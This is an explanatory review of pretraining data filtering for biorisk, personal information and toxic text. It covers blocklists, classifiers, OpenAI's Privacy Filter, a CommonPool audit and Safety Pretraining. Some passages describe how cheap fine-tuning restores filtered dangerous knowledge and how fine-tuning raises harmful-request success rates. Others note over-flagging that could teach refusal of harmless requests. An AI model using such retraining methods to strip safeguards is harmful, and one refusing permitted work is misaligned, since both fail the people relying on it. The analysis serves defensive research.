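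The team began with a blocklist, which it had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, write in two passes. Llama first read 15,231 of the sensitive papers and extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. It then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the sensitive papers rather than the general ones, which left 6,178. This method takes little compute because Llama makes its judgements only once, when the list is written.

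The list is broad. A published random sample of it includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", any of which could appear in a newspaper. The filter therefore flags a document only if it contains two or more listed terms. Even so, it flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million web documents in the main training set, or about 35 million.

The second stage is a small classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a freely available model for classifying text. The team trained it on about 198,000 documents. Scientific papers made up much of this set. A classifier trained only on papers might not recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text, so the team used a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also used the larger Llama model to label about 75,000 web documents.

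The classifier scores each piece of a long document from 0 to 1 and flags the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues chose that threshold because it removed about 5% of the text reserved for the final phase of training, which uses a smaller set with more science and more worked examples. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. They deliberately removed too much because they considered a missed document worse than a wrongly flagged one.

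### The classifier rescues text but cannot find it

Like the judge in Anthropic's two-step filter, the classifier can only release documents flagged by the previous stage. In the final phase, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of the documents. The classifier returned nearly half of these to the training data, leaving 4.96% of all documents excluded.

The classifier therefore corrects some of the blocklist's false alarms. It does not catch text that the blocklist misses, so a document that explains a sensitive idea in everyday words stays in the corpus.

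The classifier also failed to remove many false alarms. The team printed random examples of documents that both stages had flagged, two from each source. They include a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament abandoned because of COVID-19, a news item about the effect of the Omicron variant on oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of sentences to translate into French, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain the last one.

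O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false positive rates, and they suggest that more engineering work would improve them. The same method would work outside biology, on any topic with labelled examples, including topics that a government does not want people to discuss.

### Where the 98% recall comes from

The blocklist's published recall is 98%. Its precision is 58% on a test set of the WMDP papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% when the test set also includes some of the web documents that Llama labelled.

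The recall figure looks reassuring because it hardly changes when the web documents come in. But the team had Llama label only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist therefore catches every harmful one among them, and wrongly flags every acceptable one, because of how the team selected them. Combining the published precision and recall with the published sizes of the test sets gives approximately these counts:

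| Test documents | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Acceptable | Acceptable but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and their rewritten versions | 9,782 | 9,588 | 12,884 | 6,864 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 1,027 | 6,637 | 6,637 |
| Both together | 10,809 | 10,615 | 19,521 | 13,501 |

The bottom row gives a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%, the same figures as in the paper. So the web documents raised recall slightly and lowered precision by 14 points, but they didn't test the blocklist, because a harmful web page that the blocklist had missed could not have entered the test.

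That leaves the papers, which are a favourable test of recall because the blocklist's terms came from other papers in the same collection, on the same subjects and in the same technical vocabulary. The rewritten versions add less variety than they might, since the instructions for turning a paper into a lecture included keeping all technical terminology. A recall of 98% on such text is believable, but nobody has measured recall on forum posts, school notes or popular articles, which use fewer technical terms.

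Of all the web documents that Llama labelled, it judged about 11% harmful. If those documents are typical of what the blocklist flags on the web, its precision there is nearer 11% than 44%, measured against Llama's verdicts. The blocklist would then remove nearly eight acceptable documents for every harmful one, and just under 1% of the main training set would be harmful. That share is close to the 0.94% that the two-stage filter removed at a threshold of 0.5, which is expected because the filter's classifier was trained partly on Llama's verdicts.

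*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes 44% precision at 98% recall to O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology classifier. These figures are for the blocklist, and neither measures how it performs on web text.

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue instead that if the filters had missed much of the relevant text, the trained models would have known more. This is better evidence than the 98% figure because it depends on real documents and on what a model learned from them.

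The blocklist, the recall test and the WMDP questions all draw on the same collection of papers, which weakens the argument for high recall. A filter that recognised little beyond this collection's subjects and vocabulary would do well by all three measures. The argument therefore supports high recall for the knowledge that WMDP covers, but less so for dangerous knowledge outside the collection.

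### Effect on the trained models

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, using different combinations of the two stages. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

Models can answer many of WMDP's biology questions correctly without knowing any biology, a flaw that affects any experiment using the benchmark. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when they saw only the four options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868. They also ran a completion test, which never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

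| Main training | Final phase | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing gives 25% in the multiple-choice and completion columns. The last column averages four tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

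Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing on the completion test, but they stayed 9 to 12 points above guessing on multiple choice. Some of that margin may come from test-taking tricks that the team did not manage to exclude. The same could be true of Anthropic's models, which still scored 5.8 points above guessing.

The choice of filter made little difference to the models' scores on sensitive knowledge. The models that used the classifier in the final phase did best on general knowledge, so the classifier seems to have helped there. Most of that gain comes from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage. Each score also comes from only one model, so the ranking could change with another training run.

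Removing 35 million documents, most of them probably harmless, still did remarkably little damage. One reason is that web text is repetitive. Losing the basketball article matters little when thousands of others describe tournaments. Another reason is that the general tests contain little biology, so these scores can't show whether the filtered models became worse at explaining vaccines to a patient.

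Filtering also made the knowledge harder to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given the best safeguards after training. This matters for open models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

The protection is modest when measured by the cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a retraining run of this kind costs less than $100 in computing time. In their experiments, which involved the AI Security Institute, removing viral proteins from the training data of protein models made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. About $80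 of computing restored even the largest model's performance on viral proteins.

Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. But an attacker may not need to retrain a model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models could use it.

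### What labelling errors cost

Neither 2025 filter shows how much each mistake matters, because neither team knew its filter's error rate on real text. Later experiments introduced errors on purpose, using harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones because models small enough to train repeatedly have few dangerous abilities to measure.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Token filtering can remove a sentence on salmonella from an article about greenhouse farming and keep the rest. The training software either ignores the flagged tokens when it updates the model or replaces them with a blank marker.

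Single tokens are hard to label because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. A Claude model read short descriptions of the features and picked out the medical ones. Tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features counted as medical, as did neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The researchers then trained a small classifier on these labels, which is another case of label distillation.

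For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering, which replaced medical tokens, left a model about as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also reduced knowledge of biology less for the same loss of medical knowledge.

To measure how errors affect filtering, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels between medical and acceptable, then trained new models on the result. The first small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. The unaltered classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in twenty raises that to about 15%.

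Flipping labels at random only crudely imitates real mistakes, which tend to cluster. A classifier that fails to recognise slang will miss most documents written in slang, and a model could then learn a whole topic from them. A random error rate of 5% would instead leave gaps in what the model learns about every topic.

As a remedy, the paper proposes lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the harmful text, and accepting the loss of good text. This works best when the developer can afford a larger model, because it can learn what it needs from the acceptable text that remains. O'Brien and colleagues had made a similar choice when they set their threshold at 0.0105. However, aggressive filtering makes models worse on all subjects, and the damage to acceptable ones grows with the amount of text removed.

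In another experiment relevant to label distillation, Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier, used it to label fresh text and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one when the labels applied to tokens, but consistently less accurate when they applied to whole documents. Audits usually distil labels for whole documents, as Microsoft did with HarmFormer, so a developer can't count on a better small model to correct a poor judge's mistakes.

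Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the effect of harmful documents that a filter misses. They reserve a small part of a model's network for the unwanted subject. Documents labeled harmful change only that part during training, and the developer sets it to zero afterward. Documents that the filter missed have no label, but they turn out to change mainly the reserved part too, because the model already uses it for that subject.

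Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model quickly learned Spanish once even a few stories slipped through. With the reserved network, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the remaining model about as much as 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that amount, would have taught an ordinary one.

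A second test on English Wikipedia shows the harm overfiltering can do. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strict filter suppressed biology barely better than the narrow one, but it left the model as weak on those neighbouring subjects as an ordinary model trained with a third of the computation. The narrow filter weakened the model on them as much as a 7% cut in computation would. The reserved network suppressed biology somewhat better than either filter and fell between them on neighbouring subjects, but it made learning everything else about 5% less efficient.

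These models had at most 254 million parameters, and researchers disagree about how well filtering works on larger ones. Shilov and colleagues point to experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents behave the same way, a larger corpus needs a more accurate filter. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and the protein experiments showed the same trend. But Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and their largest model is far too small to settle whether this happens.

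In *DETER*, the newest proposal, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical documents out of a corpus, then use some of the removed documents during training to push the model away from the subject. After filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of retraining on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. With the added step, it needed 20 times as much. Wrong flags matter more under this method, because a wrongly flagged document is removed and training may also work against what it contains. Glarou and Jaggi limit that risk by using only the documents with the highest medical scores for the added step, but they have not measured how classifier errors affect the result.

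## OpenAI's Privacy Filter and the search for personal information

Text about biological weapons often fills a whole document, which a developer can delete. Personal information turns up in small pieces on pages that are otherwise worth keeping, such as a mobile number at the foot of a recipe blog or a patient's name in a court report. Developers therefore often mask the private words and keep the rest, so the software has to find exactly where those words start and end.

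### What patterns can find

The oldest method is to search for a fixed format. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as some letters and digits, an @ sign, more letters, a full stop and an ending like "com". Software can use this one to find almost every normally written email address in a corpus. Payment card numbers are nearly as easy to find, because they have a known length and a fixed rule determines their last digit from the others.

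Many private facts have no fixed format. *A Benchmark for Semantic Sensitive Information in LLMs' Outputs* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structured sensitive information, which is a noun phrase such as an email address, from semantic sensitive information, which is a statement, with at least a subject and a predicate, that could harm the person or thing it is about. One example of the semantic kind is a sentence about Taylor Swift's support for Democratic candidates. The definition covers personal attributes such as religion and political opinion, claims that damage a reputation, and dangerous falsehoods, such as the claim that disinfectant cures COVID-19. Only the personal attributes, which would include a health condition mentioned in passing, are clearly a matter of privacy.

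Zhang and colleagues studied chatbots' answers, not training data, but they tested whether a model can recognise such statements. GPT-4o matched the majority view of five people 95% of the time on whether an answer contained one. It was worse at marking the right words, which masking depends on. The words that both GPT-4o and the people marked made up only 55% of the words that either marked, though the researchers pooled everything that any of the five people had marked, which probably lowers this figure.

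Several details that are harmless on their own can also identify a person together, as they do Marta in the invented forum post. To catch this, software would have to combine details from across the text and work out who could recognise her.

### How Privacy Filter labels a text

OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes Privacy Filter as a tool for detecting and masking personal information in training data. In April 2026 OpenAI released a version that anyone can download, and it lists preparing training data among the intended uses (OpenAI, 2026). This version is small enough to run on a laptop, so a developer can clean private text without sending it to another company.

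Privacy Filter began as an ordinary language model. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels each token in the text, and let the model use the words after each token as well as those before it. It labels a whole text in one pass, which takes far less computation than having a language model judge reason about the text.

The labels cover eight categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The first six count only if they belong to or identify a private person, though a web address also counts if it is meant for a private audience. Each category has four labels, which show whether a token begins a passage, continues it, ends it or is the whole of it. One more label, for ordinary text, brings the total to 33.

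Choosing the likeliest label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the text contains the name "Rosa Lindt", each word is one token, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Label | "Rosa" | "Lindt" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| A whole name | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Start of a name | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| End of a name | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The most likely label for "Rosa" is "start of a name" and for "Lindt" is "ordinary text", but this sequence isn't permitted because the name would have no end. Privacy Filter uses a standard method called the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring permitted sequence. In a simplified version, the sequence "start, end" scores 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Treating "Rosa" as a whole name and "Lindt" as ordinary text scores 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11, and treating both as ordinary text scores 0.045. The filter therefore picks "start, end"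 and masks the full name.

Users can adjust this step with six settings that make the filter more or less likely to start, continue or end a masked passage. If a user tripled the weight of ordinary text for each token, treating both words as ordinary would get the highest score, 0.405, so the name would stay unmasked. Settings like this raise precision and lower recall, while the opposite settings mask more text and catch more private information.

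None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers health, religion or sexuality, and changing the categories takes further training, as with other classifiers. In the post about Marta, the filter could mask her name, and perhaps the date, but it has no label for the tablets. If the post still mentions the house and the ferry, her neighbours will still know who she is. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

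The filter can also mask too much. In the business email that OpenAI chose as an example for its announcement, it masks a product's launch date as a private date. OpenAI's definition covers only dates that identify a private person, and this one doesn't.

### How OpenAI corrected the test

OpenAI's main test was PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.) Privacy Filter scored higher after the company corrected the test's labels:

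| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| After the review | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |

These scores count single tokens. For whole passages, F1 rose from 92.6% to 94.2%.

De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe the correction most fully in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. They first used fixed rules to remove plainly wrong labels, such as one on the word "Unknown". The scores in the first row are based on the labels left after this step, not the original labels.

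The team then reviewed passages that Privacy Filter had flagged but the test had not labelled. They used GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, to check each one in context for a missing label. It found about 10,000, and the team stopped counting those passages as errors. People checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them. If the 100 were a random sample, GPT-5.4's true error rate on these decisions is probably below 3%. However, the reviewers could already see its verdicts, which makes agreement more likely.

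Most of these corrections were therefore probably right, but the procedure still favours the model. Suppose the test's makers forgot to label 100 names and Privacy Filter found 80 of them. The review would change those 80 from false alarms to correct detections, raising the filter's measured precision. The other 20 should count as misses, but nobody would check them because neither the test nor the filter had marked them.

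The team also tried using GPT-5.4 to check the reverse case, passages that the test had labelled but Privacy Filter had not flagged. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 85% of these, so the team left the labels alone. Some were probably wrong, and removing them would have raised the filter's recall, so not all of the bias favours the filter. A fairer correction would have people label a random sample of the texts without seeing any model's output.

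OpenAI describes the corrected score as state of the art, but the model card gives no scores for rival systems on the corrected test. A fair comparison would require reviewing those systems' apparent false alarms in the same way.

Where public training data lacked labels, a model in the GPT-5 family supplied them, and the reviewer, GPT-5.4, belongs to the same family. If these models tend to treat a shop's phone number as private, Privacy Filter could learn that error from the labels, and GPT-5.4 could then mark it as correct. HarmFormer's test against GPT-4o's labels had a similar weakness. For Privacy Filter, the only independent check is the 100 decisions that people reviewed.

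### How it does on other text

Privacy Filter relies heavily on nearby words that signal a private detail. In synthetic English sentences, de Bourcy and colleagues put a clue such as "my home landline number" before the detail, put it after, or left it out. Recall was 86% with the clue before, 71% with it after and 58% without it. Some misses without a clue are reasonable, since nobody could be sure a bare string of digits is a phone number. Addresses are a more serious weakness, because the filter found only 41% of them even when a clue came first.

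The filter is also less reliable when the clue that identifies personal information is far from it. In one test, a person says early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. The team suspects that the training data contained too few such cases, but the design may also contribute. At each of the model's eight layers, a token can use information from 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel about 1,000 tokens at most, however much the model is trained.

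Security Boulevard's *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026) reports a much worse result. At its default settings, Privacy Filter found only 10% of the personal information in crawled web text and 38% in health records. The article promotes Textual, a rival commercial product that it compares with the filter, so its choice of texts and labels may well favour Textual. The result still matters because a training corpus, unlike OpenAI's main test, consists largely of crawled web text.

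*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) is the broadest evaluation, covering 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. Uppala counted a passage as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the same characters as the reference label. The filter's F1 was 0.86 on synthetic text of the kind OpenAI had used, 0.60 on English customer-support messages and 0.46 on synthetic medical consultations. The filter masked too much on most of the privacy benchmarks. In the medical consultations, it found 82% of the labelled passages, but only 32% of the passages it flagged were correct. The comparison with Textual suggests that the filter masks too little, so an auditor can't assume in advance which error it will make.

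Uppala also tested GPT-4o on the same task. It scored higher than Privacy Filter on the medical texts (F1 of 0.70) and lower on the synthetic benchmark (0.54). Uppala attributes the difference to GPT-4o finding private details outside Privacy Filter's eight categories but often misjudging exactly where those details start and end. Such a model may be more useful for deciding which documents need attention than for masking words inside them.

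Uppala found that an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, overtook Privacy Filter after training on between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the text. This finding needs particular caution because Uppala gave XLM-RoBERTa credit for overlapping a labelled passage, while Privacy Filter had to match it exactly. If both models were scored the same way, XLM-RoBERTa might need more examples to overtake Privacy Filter.

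### Names in Cyrillic and Arabic script

The filter's lowest F1 scores in Uppala's evaluation were 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Farsi, which uses Arabic script. Scores this low mean the filter was almost useless on the test. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, it scored 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic.

OpenAI's tests covered all of the filter's categories, including emails and phone numbers, which look much the same in any language. Uppala's covered only people's names, in a general collection of encyclopedic and news text. Many people named in such text are public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is supposed to leave unmasked. If it leaves a footballer's name unmasked, Uppala's method counts that as a miss. This probably helps to explain why the filter scored only 0.40 in English on the same collection.

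The published figures don't show why Ukrainian and Farsi scored so much lower than English. Uppala tested whether the filter breaks words in some scripts into more tokens, and found that this explains little of the gap. Hindi words break into more tokens than Farsi words, yet Hindi scored 0.27. Uppala thinks gaps in the training data are the most likely cause. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Italian and Portuguese use the same script as English and scored only 0.05 and 0.07. The strict scoring could also contribute, since a name marked with one extra character at the end counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

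According to Uppala, there is no large benchmark yet with labeled private information in Arabic and Cyrillic script, so the filter's true recall on such text is unknown. A developer with a lot of Ukrainian or Farsi text has good reason to check a sample before relying on the filter.

### What counts as personal information

Some of the filter's apparent errors come from differences in how personal information is defined. The medical benchmark counts only information about the person asking the question, so masking the name of that person's sister counts as an error. De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of the training examples from the benchmark's medical and legal questions, and its F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96. Much of this gain probably came from learning the benchmark's definition rather than getting better at recognising names.

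Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured how much definitions matter. They wrote detailed rules for 12 kinds of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel two benchmarks accordingly. They then scored the same detector outputs against the old and new labels. The table shows the recall of their own detector on one of the benchmarks:

| Identifier | Original labels | New labels |
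|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Credit card number | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Passport number | 74.0% | 96.7% |
| Driving licence number | 30.6% | 90.9% |
| Social Security number | 23.7% | 92.3% |

Recall for Social Security numbers differs by 69 percentage points between the original labels and the new rules, even though the detector's output is the same. The new rules require some evidence in the text of what a number is, but many of the original labels lack it. For example, the original labels count the code in the benchmark sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport.

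Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on labels that GPT-5 Mini had produced under the same rules, so it was bound to do better on the new labels. To check the new labels, they gave a sample of the disputed cases to two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On this benchmark, the two models chose the new labels 68% and 72% of the time, so the new labels are probably better, but not always right. In one case where both models chose the original label, the text contained a number in the format of a Swiss social security number but didn't say what it was, though a reader who knew the format would recognise it.

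Definitions matter much less for identifiers with an obvious format. Privacy Filter's recall on this benchmark was 99.0% for email addresses and about 95% for phone numbers under both sets of labels. Hsu and Berlin could compare it only on these two types, because its other categories did not match theirs closely enough. Even phone numbers are open to interpretation, since their detector flags a company's switchboard number and Privacy Filter does not. A developer who wants to protect individuals may prefer Privacy Filter's narrower definition.

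### What automated cleaning left in CommonPool

An audit of a real dataset gives a better idea of what automated cleaning misses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that comes, like many text corpora, from Common Crawl. Its makers had filtered out sexual and toxic material and used software to detect faces, which the standard download program blurs.

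Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million items. They extracted the text visible in the images, then searched it and the captions with keywords and with Presidio, an open-source tool that combines patterns with a model for recognising names. Presidio flagged about 4,100 captions for government identity numbers and 1,800 for financial ones. Many of these flags were false alarms, often on random strings of digits, so the researchers counted only what they had confirmed manually.

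They confirmed images of credit cards, passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. They also found a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. In 142 items, the text linked a person's full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. One caption named a school student at an event for queer people. The picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview, so the student had probably agreed to appear in the article but not in training data.

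The search for CVs shows how much checking a reliable count requires. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, but only 805 showed a legible CV or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. For 168 of those, the researchers found an online profile or news report that matched the document on at least three details, such as a job title or a graduation year. Since the sample was a thousandth of the collection, 168 cases imply about 168,000 in total, with a margin of error of 32,000 either way. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords missed some CVs and some real applicants have no public profile.

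To test the face detection, the researchers ran a second program, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original software had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed real human faces, and the rest were drawings or mistakes. Most of the real faces were small and hard to make out, though some were sharp. At that rate, at least 100 million images in CommonPool contain faces that the original software missed.

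The original software had not performed especially badly. It found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, roughly 29 for every image with faces that it missed and Rekognition caught. This comparison leaves out faces that both programs missed. Across billions of images, even a filter with high recall misses a very large number of faces.

### How private people and models think a text is

People often disagree about how private a piece of writing is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate 250 texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts included emails, tweets, product reviews, medical questions and posts from mental-health forums. Each person rated 20 texts, so each text received about 55 human ratings.

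The human raters often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39). The models agreed more closely with the average human rating than with individual people, and Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that the models capture a general human view of privacy. But averaging 55 ratings removes most of the individual disagreement, so almost any sensible rater would match the average better than single people. The comparison doesn't show that models judge privacy better than a person would.

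Models also agreed with each other, especially when they came from the same company. The three OpenAI models had an alpha of 0.98, so using all three tells an auditor little more than using one.

Meisenbacher and colleagues report that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do. The models' ratings averaged 2.6 and the people's averaged 2.4, but the smallest models account for much of the difference. The smallest Llama model averaged 3.6. Several of the more capable models gave lower ratings than people did, including GPT-4o at 2.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.1.

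The averages also hide differences between kinds of text. GPT-4o rated posts from one mental-health forum slightly more private than people did, at 3.4 against 3.2. It gave the tweets an average of 1.0, the lowest possible score, while people gave them 1.6. If it judged a corpus this way, it might overlook private details in casual writing that people would notice. The sample had only 25 tweets, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not share this pattern.

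The participants' explanations account for some of their disagreement. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others judged by topic and considered mental health private whoever the writer was. The models nearly always considered both identifiability and topic. An anonymous post about depression can stay in a training corpus under the first participant's rule but is private under the others'. A written policy for a model judge has to specify which rule applies.

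## Scoring and rewriting harmful text: Safety Pretraining and Common Corpus

Instead of deleting a document that an auditor has flagged, developers can rewrite it, attach a warning, or mark it so that the model learns to treat it differently. The choice changes the effect of a wrong flag. If a developer deletes a harmless page, the corpus loses one page among millions. If a language model rewrites the page, most of the content may survive, but the rewrite can add mistakes. Harmful pages that the auditor misses stay in the corpus unchanged either way.

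Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several of these options in *Safety Pretraining*. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on differently treated text, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

### A safety score from 0 to 5

The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score a sample of FineWeb pages and give a short reason for each score. If parts of a page merit different scores, the page gets the highest one.

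| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | The word "damn", a passing mention of alcohol |
| 2 | A minor insult, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Calls for violence, personal details published without consent |

The lower half of this scale measures sensitivity more than harm, since an ordinary news report about an election could score 2. The invented post about Marta should get the top score of 5, the same as a call for murder.

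The team scored the full corpus with two models and kept the higher of the two scores. The first model was Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, which received the same prompt. The second was a small classifier whose training examples included 9,000 from sources known to be toxic.

The team tested the scorers on pages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled:

| Scorer | Recall, pages scoring 1 or more | Recall, pages scoring 3 or more |
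|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety model) | 10% | 26% |
| Small classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 95% | 75% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, not with people. Llama Guard does badly partly because Meta did not design it to flag mentions of alcohol. The combination of Qwen and the small classifier, in the last row, missed 25% of the pages scoring 3 or more. It would have missed about 15% if the two made unrelated mistakes, so they tend to overlook the same pages. Maini and colleagues give no precision for the combination, but acknowledge that it assigns positive scores to too many pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 0.

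The team made little use of human scores. While choosing a model, it compared the candidate models' scores on 128 pages with scores from GPT-4o-mini and from people, but it published no agreement figures. Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and the people scored 0. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because the article opens with a joke about the sun, and its stated reasons were self-harm and radiation. The Llama models also failed to follow the required answer format about a quarter of the time.

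### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in a randomly chosen style, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast script or a conversation between parent and child. Its instructions were to keep all the main ideas, explain why they were sensitive and make every sentence safe to quote on its own. Summaries produced with an earlier prompt had left out too much. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

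In one published example, the original text is the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption gives the place and year, says the victims were Black, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the published excerpt of the rewrite, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent connects lynching with racism. The excerpt leaves out the place, the year and the victims' race, and adds the trees, which the original doesn't mention. The team didn't measure how often rewriting loses or invents facts.

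Pages scoring 4 or 5 were rewritten more drastically. A model turned each one into a dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant refuses and explains why. Llama then turned the dialogues into educational articles about the ethical point. Wrong flags do more harm here than when flagged pages are simply deleted. If the sunglasses article, which scored 4, had gone through this step, the model being trained would have learned to refuse a harmless request. The team found no such loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, although it acknowledges a modest loss in the paper's introduction.

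### The data safety report card

Maini and colleagues propose that every published dataset come with a "data safety report card". The card would report the distribution of safety scores in a sample and how many times listed phrases in 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. Readers could then compare datasets before training a model.

The score distribution depends on a scorer that is known to flag too much. The phrase counts, like a blocklist, also pick up harmless text. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", "give up" and "do it yourself", so a website about home repairs would raise the count. Rewritten text contains fewer of the listed phrases, but this mostly shows that Llama followed its prompts, which told it to avoid harmful wording.

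### What each step did to the model

After the main training, the team taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. The team next fine-tuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless training of this kind can make a model refuse harmful requests less often. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning.

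| Training text | Attack success | Average of nine general tests | TriviaQA (recall of facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Also rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Also refusals | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| Also moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

A further step brought the rate down to about 8%. The team inserted copies of a special marker at random places in unsafe text, equal to 5% of the text's length, so that the model would associate the marker with such text. While the model generates an answer, software can discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

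Safety Pretraining concludes that removing harmful text hurts and rewriting it helps. The claim about removal is too strong. Keeping only pages that score 0 means discarding pages for a mild swear word, and most developers would remove far less. Deleting only the pages scoring 4 or 5 would have been a fairer test, but the paper reports no such model. The refusals and moral lessons are also weak evidence about rewriting itself, because they train the model directly in the behaviour that the test measures. The fall from 43.8% to 33.6% is the best evidence for rewriting, though the paper gives no margin of error for it.

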